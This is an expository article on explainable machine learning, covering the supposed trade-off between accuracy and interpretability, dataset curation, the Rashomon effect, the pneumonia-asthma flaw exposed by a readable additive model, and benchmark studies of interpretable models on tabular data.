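# Trade-offs between accuracy, comprehensibility and dataset curation in explainable AI

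## What accuracy, comprehensibility and curation mean, and how they can conflict

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning concerned with models whose behaviour people can understand. A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction. A computer finds the rule by fitting it to examples, called the training data. For example, a hospital might fit a model to past patients' records to estimate a new patient's risk of death. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card. Others contain billions of numbers and are called black-box models, because a person could not follow them even if every number were visible.

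People who build or evaluate models usually want accurate predictions, a model they can understand, and data sound enough for the results to hold in other settings. Researchers have argued for decades over whether accuracy and comprehensibility conflict. Curation, the preparation of the data, gets less attention in that debate, though it affects both.

### Accuracy

In everyday use, accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz define it more generally in terms of average loss, where loss measures how far each prediction is from the true value. Accuracy should be judged on held-out data, meaning cases the analyst set aside before training, because a model can score well on its training cases by memorising them.

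Suppose a model estimates the risk of death for ten held-out patients. The two who died had estimated risks of 0.45 and 0.30, and the eight who survived had 0.40, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. If the hospital treats any risk above 0.5 as a prediction of death, the model predicts that everyone survives and is 80% accurate. A rule that assigns every patient a risk of 0.2 is also 80% accurate, even though it doesn't distinguish between patients.

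The AUC (area under the curve) distinguishes these two. It is the chance that a random positive case, here a patient who died, ranks above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Two deaths and eight survivors make 16 pairs. The patient at 0.45 outranks all eight survivors and the patient at 0.30 outranks six, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. The constant rule ties in every pair, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. But AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are the right size. Halving every risk would leave the AUC at 0.875, but a doctor who took the halved figures for real probabilities would be badly misled.

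Testing on held-out data also has a limit, because a good score indicates good results only on similar cases. Analysts typically split one collection of cases at random, as Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), so the held-out part shares any peculiarities of that collection.

### Three senses of comprehensibility

Lipton's paper also supplies the usual terms for describing how a person can follow a model. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that a computer found in Florida court data. The entire model is a rule that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more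 than three prior offences, and otherwise predicts no arrest.

A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, even when there are too many to keep in mind at once. *Algorithmic transparency* is weaker still and concerns only the training procedure. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and one can prove that its training converges to a unique solution. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of simple units.

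A model's type does not determine which of the three senses it satisfies. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Even in an enormous tree, any single case may pass through only a few questions, so a person might check one prediction by hand without understanding the whole tree. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as nested, with every simulatable model also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This seems too simple, because a person can work through a three-line rule about an anonymised input called "V17" without being able to say what the rule means.

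There is no standard way to measure any of this. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output (to measure simulatability) and about what happens as one variable moves within a range (to measure decomposability). Size is a proxy that is easier to measure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, but this does not show whether a given reader can simulate them.

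### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is one that a person can read directly. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model that a separate method produces after training. The two can look alike on the page.

The additive model (GAM, for generalized additive model) is the interpretable form that matters most for tables of data. It adds up one curve per input:

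$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{blood pressure}) + \dots$$

Here p is the risk, b is a constant, and each f is a curve that anyone can plot and inspect. Say b is −3.0, an age of 80 adds 1.2, low blood pressure adds 0.8 and nothing else contributes. The sum is −1.0, which corresponds to a risk of about 27%. The curves make such a model much more flexible than a linear one, which has to make risk rise or fall with age at a constant rate. Rudin (2025) observes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the risk of reoffending, by contrast, should fall with age and then level off. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, builds its curves from a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

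A feature attribution divides a single prediction among the inputs. If a black-box model puts the same patient's risk at 27% and the average patient's at 10%, an attribution might assign 9 of the 17 extra points to age, 6 to blood pressure and 2 to pulse. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case, and SHAP averages how much each input changes the output across many combinations of the others. The resulting list resembles the terms of an additive model, but those terms are the model's actual calculation, while an attribution only summarises the black box from outside. Other summaries are possible, and Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) write in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that explanations "are almost never unique".

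A saliency map does the same job for images. In its simplest form, it measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel and colours the picture to match, so a photograph of a dog might be highlighted around the head. Rudin's 2018 paper reproduces two saliency maps for one photograph of a Siberian husky. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network computes from them.

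An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes the model's computation. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations can never be perfectly faithful, because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation can also match a model's predictions without being faithful. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a second model that used race could approximate the predictions fairly well and still misdescribe how the original makes them.

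The argument is sound about faithfulness, but it does not follow that a partial account is useless. Mattioli and colleagues note that any explanation short enough to understand has to leave things out, and that even a readable model would overwhelm a reader if it were described completely, along with its training data. A partial account should therefore be judged by whether the omitted part would have changed someone's mind.

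### Curation

Dataset curation means selecting, cleaning, labelling, de-duplicating, combining and documenting data before training or testing. In a medical dataset, this can involve deciding which patients to include, converting two hospitals' measurements to the same units, finding duplicate scans filed under different names, and recording what was done.

Curation errors can inflate measured accuracy. One such error is leakage, where the training data contain information that would not be available at prediction time, such as a billing code that a clerk enters only after the patient has died. Having copies of the same case in both the training and test sets has a similar effect. Another error is the shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but not where people will use the model. For example, if every photograph of a sick animal came from one clinic, a model could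 predict illness from the clinic's floor tiles. Multi-source data, pooled from several hospitals, websites or instruments, can remove shortcuts by adding variety, but can also introduce them if the proportion of positive cases differs between sources.

Careful curation can appear to conflict with accuracy, because removing the leaked billing code lowers the test score even though the model could not have used that code in practice. The conflict between curation and comprehensibility is harder to resolve. Anonymising the inputs, or merging many raw columns into a few engineered ones, may be good practice for privacy or prediction, but it makes the model less decomposable by Lipton's criterion.

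Comprehensibility can also help with curation. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from typed trouble tickets, inspection reports and cable records that went back to the late nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models and showing them to the power engineers exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Fixing these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did. Rudin took part in the project and doesn't quantify the improvement, but the mechanism is plausible because experts can only object to a model they can read.

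### Three levels of replication

*Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) notes that authors have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" with opposite meanings, and does not distinguish between them. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) reports that the US National Academies associate reproducibility with the original data and code, and replicability with new data. Machine learning needs a level between these two, because training the same kind of model twice on the same data can produce two different models.

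| Level | What changes | Question about predictions | Question about explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing: same code, same data | Do the published scores come out again? | Do the same curves, attributions or maps come out? |
| Retrain | The random starting point, the sample of training cases or the implementation | Is accuracy about the same? | Do the same features still appear to matter? |
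| New data | The patients, texts, countries or years | Does accuracy hold up? | Do the features matter in the same way there? |

A rerun is the least informative test. It is more likely to give the same result, but *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes that the result may still be wrong because of errors or biases in the code or data. New data are the most informative and the hardest to get. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) cites an attempt to replicate published models of patient mortality, where the original papers described their patients in too little detail to assemble a comparable group.

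Retraining a model can change its explanation of the data while barely changing its accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data. Breiman found the same problem in decision trees, which are easier to read. Removing a random 2–3% of the training cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. An earlier analysis of 155 hepatitis patients had picked out four important variables, but when Diaconis and Efron repeated the selection on 500 random resamples of the patients, none of the four reappeared in more than 60% of them. Even if each of these models were easy to read, a doctor would be unwise to take any one of them as the truth about hepatitis.

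Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models in a chosen class F whose error L is within a small tolerance ε of the best:

$$\{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^{*}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where f* is the model with the lowest error.

### Where the supposed trade-off came from

Breiman's 2001 paper is also an early and blunt statement that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict". Breiman graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. Random forests, in which about a hundred trees vote, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forest's advantage over a single tree varied by dataset. It cut the test error from 12.4% to 3.4% on recognising printed letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. Breiman advised pursuing accuracy first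 and then trying to understand why the model works, since the aim was reliable information and a simple model was only one way of getting it.

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, was about to fund a large programme on explainable AI. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. At a briefing the next day, the programme's manager showed a chart of this idea (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, slides). It plots types of model by accuracy against explainability, with deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable and decision trees at the opposite end. People usually cite the version printed in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019).

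Rudin objected in a journal article the same year that the chart is not based on data from any experiment and its axes have no units. The chart suggests that algorithms are compared on one fixed dataset, but in practice analysts study the results, fix the data and try again. It is also unclear which algorithms the chart compares, and comparing a tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would not be fair.

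Some of this criticism is misplaced. Gunning and Aha call the graph "notional", the 2016 slides had already put that word on the explainability axis, and the programme aimed to find methods that would improve on the trade-off the curve showed. But they also state as fact that the most explainable methods are often the least accurate, and they give no measurements. Rudin's counterexample was the three-line arrest rule, which was about as accurate on the Florida data as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand and its owner keeps it secret. The result shows that its secrecy and many inputs didn't make it more accurate than the rule, but it is little evidence of how accurate a modern black-box model could be.

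Rudin's 2025 essay gives a more general reason to doubt the trade-off. When outcomes are noisy, so that two people with identical records may fare differently, complex models tend to fit the noise and do worse on held-out data. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of the candidates perform about equally well. This makes the Rashomon set large, and a large set of good models probably contains some simple ones. The argument requires enough noise and a simple class that can approximate the complex one. Object recognition lacks the noise, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin grants that complex networks dominate there. Breiman's letters and diabetes figures fit this division well. Benchmarks on tabular data test it more directly.

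Grote and Buchholz count a choice as a real trade-off only if it is impossible to satisfy both aims at once and each option is better than the other in some respect that matters. If a readable model predicts as well as the black box, there is no trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility.

### Accepted, and deserving to be accepted

People accept a model when they act on its predictions or adopt it for use, whether or not they should. Lipton observes that "trust" can mean confidence that a model performs well, for which a good accuracy score would be enough. It can also mean merely feeling at ease with a model one understands, even if the understanding serves no purpose. Gunning and Aha likewise distinguish appropriate from inappropriate trust, and DARPA's evaluation plan listed users' satisfaction with an explanation separately from their task performance.

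Explanations could increase acceptance while reducing warranted acceptance, which means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. In an invented example, a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, users accept 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. With a persuasive explanation for each, they accept 76 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Acceptance rises from 75 to 94, but the number of correct decisions, including rejections of wrong recommendations, falls from 85 to 78. Experiments with real users have tested whether this happens.

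Courts, regulators and scientific journals can make the same mistake on a larger scale, by adopting a model because it comes with an explanation. The same questions therefore apply to a hospital risk score, a language model and a credit score:

- Where did the data come from, who checked them, and what did the checking change?
- How accurate is the model on held-out data, and how much better is it than the best readable alternative?
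- Who can follow it, and in which sense? If the explanation is post-hoc, how faithful is it?
- Do the predictions recur on a rerun, after retraining and on new data, and does the explanation?
- Who accepted the model or its explanation, and were they right to?
- Did gaining one of these aims really cost another, or did the conflict disappear once someone repaired the data or tried a better readable model?

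## A pneumonia risk model whose readable form exposed a flaw in its data

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment is much cheaper, and it is also safer for low-risk patients because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The researchers considered a neural network their most accurate model but decided not to use it. Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and trained a newer kind of readable model on the same records.

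### Records of patients who were all in hospital

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) studied 14,199 adults who had caught pneumonia outside hospital. Their records came from 78 hospitals in 23 US states and ran from July 1987 to December 1988. The study left out people with HIV and anyone who had been in hospital the week before. The database held more than 250 findings per patient, and clinical experts picked 46 that might be relevant to survival, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray results. The task was to predict which patients would die in hospital, as 1,542 (10.86%) did. The training set was 9,847 patients chosen at random, and the test set was the other 4,352.

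All of these people were inpatients, although the question was who could stay at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who trained one of the project's models, warned about the same assumption in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. A trial that sent patients home at random would test the assumption, but it would be unethical.

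The choice of model made little difference on these records. Cooper and colleagues took the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. Whether they took the safest 10% or the safest 60%, the death rates for the eight models stayed within one percentage point of each other. One of the eight was logistic regression, which in its basic form is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. Cooper and colleagues estimated that reliably telling another model apart from it would take about 450,000 patients on average.

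Caruana and colleagues cite a much wider gap on a second dataset, with an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. The figures come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a study of 2,287 patients at five institutions. The comparison overstates the network's advantage, since logistic regression scored 0.83 with 800 or 1,200 training patients and dropped to 0.77 only with the full 1,601, possibly because of its variable-selection method. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network's 0.863.

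### The asthma rule

The project's rule learner produced rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". According to Caruana and colleagues, it also produced a rule from one of the pneumonia datasets that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The 1995 and 1997 papers print other rules but not this one, but Caruana had worked on the original project, and the 2015 model learned the same pattern from the 14,199 records.

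Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The care was so effective that asthma patients died less often than the rest. None of the 46 inputs recorded treatment, so the benefit of intensive care showed up as a benefit of asthma. In symbols, with x for a patient's findings and t for the treatment, a model fitted to these records estimates

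$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_t P(\text{death}\mid x,t)\,P(t\mid x)$$

which averages over the treatments that such patients actually received. The doctor deciding on admission needs P(death | x, home) instead. Suppose that 20% of asthma patients would die on an ordinary ward and 8% in intensive care, and that 90% of them get intensive care. Their recorded death rate is then 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 20% = 9.2%, which is below the overall rate of about 11%. These numbers are invented. Caruana and colleagues state the cause as fact but give no admission figures, and Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021), in *GAM Changer*, with Caruana among them, call it something researchers suspect.

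The Pittsburgh team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it by retraining without the asthma patients or without the asthma input, but they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive care, and a network that therefore rated them low-risk would recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had the asthma flaw too, but the team could see the weight and change its sign, so they went ahead with that model.

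That decision probably reduced accuracy only slightly, because the models performed similarly on the first dataset. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* describes a readable rule that doctors could apply, also derived from data on the same 14,199 patients. The rule sorts patients into five classes by their risk of death within 30 days. Its developers checked it on 38,039 further inpatients and on the 2,287 patients of the second dataset.

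### An additive model with pairs

The 2015 model extends the additive form with a few terms for pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The single-feature curves f_j work as before. Each f_ij is a surface over two features, printed as a coloured grid. These pairs matter where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among cancer patients it is highest for the youngest.

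The fitting goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with a constant, so that every patient has the same predicted risk.
2. Fit a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature, and add a fraction of its output to the model. Do the same for the next feature, and cycle through all of them many times.
3. Add up all the trees that used age. The result is a curve for age made of many small steps, and the same goes for every other feature.
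4. Repeat the whole process on 100 random resamples of the patients and average the curves. The spread between the resamples gives each curve its error bars.
5. Rank all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how well they explain the errors that the single curves leave. Cross-validation, which tests on parts of the training data held back in turn, favoured keeping 10 pairs.
6. Shift every term so that it averages zero over the training patients, and adjust the constant to match the overall death rate.

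The finished model has 56 terms. Its AUC on the test patients was slightly better than that of the black-box models in the comparison:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 |
| Additive model with 10 pairs | 0.8576 |

Part of the additive model's gain over logistic regression came from learning the shape of each curve from the data. Doctors had divided age and the other measurements into ranges for logistic regression. When the additive model used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

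The neural network is missing from this comparison. Caruana and colleagues write that it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, which would put it near 0.863, a little above the additive model. The results therefore support the claim that choosing a readable model reduced accuracy very little here, but they don't show that the readable model was the most accurate.

### Reading the curves

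The vertical axis of each curve is a score in log odds. Zero is average, and each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Doctors can compare that shape with their clinical experience. A clinical user study cited in *NODE-GAM* (2021) found that doctors can interpret models of this type.

The asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, though nobody had flagged these in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier or get more of it.

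The heart-rate curve was also oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The authors checked and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored a zero for any value that was normal or missing, which applied to 91% of patients. Cooper and colleagues had documented this coding in a note under a table in 1997, so careful reading would also have revealed it.

Other flaws in the data do not show in the model's curves. The 1997 paper also explains that each finding was the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone has only the first values, so this is a form of leakage. The curve for temperature would still look sensible, because high fever would raise the predicted risk.

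Reading everything also becomes impractical as a model grows. In its second case study, the 2015 paper used 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The additive model again did about as well as boosted trees (AUC 0.7833 against 0.7835), but it had more than 4,000 terms. Instead of showing them all, the paper presented the predictions for three patients, with the six terms that raised each one's risk the most. A flaw like the asthma one lowers the predicted risk, so it would not appear among those six. Caruana (2017) told a conference that a human expert "MUST be able to understand and edit" a medical model before use. That standard is hard to meet when a model has thousands of terms, even if each term is readable.

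### One patient's score, before and after an edit

The example patient is an invented 45-year-old with asthma and mild pneumonia. The age score comes from the published curve, the constant corresponds to a death rate of about 10%, and the other scores are made up. All remaining terms are zero.

| Term | Patient's value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | −2.20 |
| Age | 45 | −0.27 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.30 |
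| Number of chronic diseases | 1 | −0.05 |
| Blood urea | normal | −0.45 |
| Breathing rate | normal | −0.35 |
| Temperature | 38 °C | −0.28 |
| Age and breathing rate together | 45, normal | −0.10 |
| **Total** | | **−4.00** |

A total of −4.00 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. A hospital that sends home everyone below 2% would send this patient home.

Either of two edits to the asthma term would get this patient admitted. Deleting the term sets its score to zero, which raises the total to −3.70 and the risk to 2.4%. The deletion leaves the average score across patients unchanged because every term averages zero. A doctor can instead redraw the term so that asthma scores +0.30, which raises the total to −3.40 and the risk to 3.2%.

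But the doctor can't work out the right value from the records, because they include no asthma patients treated at home. Deletion treats asthma as harmless, which is still too optimistic if these patients are in much greater danger than others. The redrawn value therefore has to come from medical judgement.

Testing the edited model doesn't show whether an edit was correct, because the test patients came from the same hospitals, where asthma patients survived unusually often. A correct edit will therefore tend to lower the AUC. Wang and colleagues built a tool in which doctors can drag, smooth or flatten a curve while a panel shows the effect on accuracy. The panel helps catch careless edits, but a doctor who undid every edit that reduced accuracy would put the asthma flaw back.

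### What the edit leaves behind

An edit changes one term, but other features may carry part of the same signal. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value. Then for any function h,

$$f_1(x)+f_2(x)=\big[f_1(x)+h(x)\big]+\big[f_2(x)-h(x)\big]$$

so the data fix only the sum of the two curves, and the fitting method determines how it is split. Features that merely overlap have a milder version of this problem. Suppose intensive care lowers asthma patients' scores by 0.6. The model might assign −0.3 of that to asthma, −0.2 to wheezing and −0.1 to chronic lung disease, all of which are inputs here. Deleting the asthma term would then repair only half of the error for a patient who has all three. The number of chronic diseases is also an input, and asthma is one of the ten conditions it counts.

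Removing the asthma input and retraining could be worse than editing the asthma term in place, which leaves the other curves unchanged. Retraining would shift the curves for wheezing and other related inputs to compensate for the lost signal. Caruana and colleagues warn that this happens whenever someone adds or drops a correlated feature. The retrained model would have no visible asthma term but would still underestimate the risk for many asthma patients.

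Wang and colleagues' tool helps doctors find such overlaps. When a doctor selects part of a curve, the tool compares the affected patients with all the others on every feature and ranks the features by how much the two groups differ. A doctor who selected the asthma patients would presumably see wheezing and the disease count near the top. The tool doesn't calculate how much of the asthma effect went into the curves for those two features, and the doctor would have to decide whether to edit them too.

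The doctor can also be wrong. On the pneumonia data, predicted risk drops sharply after age 100, and Wang and colleagues use this drop as an example of something to flatten. Caruana and colleagues also think it is probably an artefact of having so few patients that old, but they mention that people who live past 100 may be genetically unusual and hardier.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

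The curves so far come from one fitting method. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several methods on ten datasets, including the pneumonia records. The best methods were almost equally accurate but often produced different curves. On the Florida court data, for instance, one additive model (AUC 0.745) showed no effect of race on reoffending, while another (AUC 0.743) showed a strong effect.

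The method that found no effect of race is greedy, meaning that at each step it picks the feature that most reduces the error. A weaker feature then gets little or no weight if a stronger, correlated one can stand in for it. The standard EBM takes the features in turn, so each has a chance to contribute. On the pneumonia data the two versions had AUCs of 0.847 and 0.853. Chang and colleagues don't discuss the asthma term. A greedy method could have left it near zero and hidden the pattern in other features, so the flaw was visible partly because of how the model was fitted.

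To measure how far curves can be trusted, Chang and colleagues needed data with known true curves, so they kept the real patients' features and replaced the real outcomes with ones generated by a known additive model. They then checked how closely each method recovered that model's curves. They did this with five generating models and kept each method's worst score, on a scale where 0 is the worst method in a test and 100 is the best. On the pneumonia patients, the EBM scored 40.0 and a method based on splines, which are smooth curves, scored 3.6, although their AUCs on the real outcomes were practically the same (0.853 and 0.852). A good AUC is therefore weak evidence that a model's curves are right. The scale is relative, though, so 3.6 doesn't mean that the spline method's curves were almost entirely wrong.

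Smooth curves also hide some errors in the data. In a set of intensive-care records, someone had filled in missing values of a lung measurement with the average, 332. Mostly healthier patients lacked the measurement, so the EBM's curve showed a sudden drop in risk at exactly 332. The spline blurred this drop across a wide range of values. The EBM also showed dips in risk at blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. If they are right, treatment made these patients appear to be at lower risk, as it did for the patients with asthma.

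Jumps don't prove anything, though. When Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based methods still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. A sudden step or a disagreement between two methods is a reason to look at the records. Because of the Rashomon effect, there are usually many models to compare.

The asthma pattern does well by this standard, since it appeared in a rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model. It would probably recur in new records too, as long as hospitals kept giving asthma patients intensive care. Replication can rule out an accident of fitting, but it would not have revealed this flaw.

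### Checking the explanation against the data

Recent work tries to automate part of the checking. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2025), in *Does the Model Say What the Data Says?*, rank the features twice, once from the data alone and once from the model's explanation, and compare the rankings. The first ranking uses the standardised mean difference of each feature j:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{\mu_{1j}-\mu_{0j}}{s_j}$$

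Here μ₁ⱼ and μ₀ⱼ are the feature's averages in the two outcome groups, such as patients who died and those who survived, and sⱼ is its pooled standard deviation. A large absolute value means the feature separates the groups well. The second ranking comes from SHAP values for a neural network, or from how much each feature contributes to a decision tree.

On a diabetes dataset with eight features, the data ranking had a correlation of 0.952 with the SHAP ranking and 0.761 with the tree's. On the Titanic passenger list, with seven features, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.642. With so few features, correlations around 0.6 could easily arise by chance. The authors suggest that the weaker agreement may reflect interactions, for example between sex and class, that comparing one feature at a time can't detect.

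Some disagreements would be false alarms. Very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous in pneumonia, so the average temperature could be similar among patients who died and those who survived. The check would then rank temperature low, even though a good model would rank it high.

The check would probably miss the asthma flaw, because asthma patients did die less often in these records and the model reproduced that pattern. The ranking also uses absolute values, so it ignores whether a feature raises or lowers risk, and the direction of asthma's effect was the one thing that looked wrong to doctors. Salgado and colleagues call their method descriptive rather than causal, and note that it can flag features whose effects are due to other variables.

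Knowledge from outside the dataset exposed the flaw. Better data would also help, and the 2,287-patient study did include people treated at home. But when Cooper and colleagues tested the neural network on 686 of the study's patients in 2005, their test again relied on the old assumption. The network recommended home treatment for 394 patients, of whom only five (1.3%) had died or become severely ill. Of those 394, 132 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home.

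## How much accuracy readable models lose on tables of data

On the pneumonia records, an additive model scored slightly higher than random forests and boosted trees. Researchers have tested whether that is typical by running many models on many tables of data, in which each row is a case and each column a feature. Their answers differ, mainly because they chose different datasets and black-box models for the comparison.

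### Comparisons that found little loss

The view that simple models lose little accuracy on tabular data is old. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an analysis by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of datasets. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, says that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data and that the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate readable model is a false one.

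In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 benchmark datasets. Their wide search for good settings, with cross-validation, took 68,500 model runs, about 245 for each model on each dataset. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data. Some of them had earlier reached the same conclusion in a smaller study of five additive models and six traditional ones, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarised.

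The finding of no strict trade-off contradicts the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but it doesn't rule out additive models losing a little accuracy on most datasets. Kruschel and colleagues first posted the study in September 2024, before its formal publication and before the release of the black-box models that now lead on tabular data.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa and colleagues used many more datasets, 216 in all, but compared readable models only with each other. Their results can help someone choose among readable models, but don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using one. They tested nine methods for regression, where the model predicts a number, and seven for classification, where it predicts one of two classes. Four methods appear in both groups, so the "sixteen methods" include only twelve different ones.

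In regression, the EBM ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Decision trees and linear models did clearly worse. In classification, the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a very simple method, did worse than the others, which were hard to tell apart. Billa and colleagues also tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size and how linear it is, to predict which method would do better. This worked for regression but mostly failed for classification.

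These rankings depend on how fairly each model is set up. The developers of IGANN, an additive model built from neural networks, reported that it could outperform the EBM. Billa and colleagues found the opposite and attribute the earlier result to a setting that switched off the EBM's pair terms. The effect of these terms varies widely between datasets. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) ran the EBM with and without them on six datasets. Pair terms halved the typical error on bike-sharing records, from 99.8 to 49.4, and cut it by 16% on Californian house prices. The AUC changed by only 0.001 on a census dataset and 0.002 on a diabetes survey.

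### Why TabArena kept 51 of 1,053 datasets

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) doubted that the usual benchmark datasets were suitable for comparing models at all. They built *TabArena*, a benchmark whose maintainers keep adding models and correcting the data. They began with 1,053 distinct datasets that 13 earlier studies had used. Two of the authors then checked them by hand and kept only 51. They dropped the others for several reasons:

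- **Repetition.** Alternative versions of the same dataset accounted for 254 entries. Most came from PMLB, the collection that Billa and colleagues used. Among them were 118 datasets that someone had generated from physics equations and 62 from artificial test functions named after the statistician Jerome Friedman.
- **Size.** TabArena requires at least 500 training cases. Many of the smaller datasets came from textbooks and tutorials, and few were recent.
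- **Origin in images, text or sound.** At least 16 datasets contained handwritten digits or letters, which analysts would now give to an image model.
- **No real prediction task.** Some datasets came from a fixed formula or a simulation, and others came from surveys that nobody had meant to use for prediction.
- **Poor or undocumented preparation.** This includes leakage that could not be undone.
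- **Licences and ethics.** Erickson and colleagues left out some promising datasets only because their licences restricted sharing.
- **Related rows.** If several rows describe one person, or the task is to predict the future, a random split puts closely related cases in both the training and test sets. After all the other checks, 68 datasets failed this one and 51 passed.

Few of the datasets in earlier comparisons meet these criteria. In a well-known comparison of trees and neural networks by Grinsztajn and colleagues, 12 of the 47 datasets would qualify. In another benchmark, 13 of 196 would. These counts don't refute the earlier studies, because a dataset that fails only on its licence can still give a valid result, but they do show that a large number of datasets is weaker evidence than it seems.

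Cleaning up the datasets could widen or narrow the measured accuracy gap between readable and complex models. Digit images favour complex models, so removing them should narrow the gap. Removing small datasets could widen it, because comparisons on small datasets often show no significant difference even where one exists. With 100 test cases and an accuracy near 80%, for example, chance alone typically moves a score by about four percentage points.

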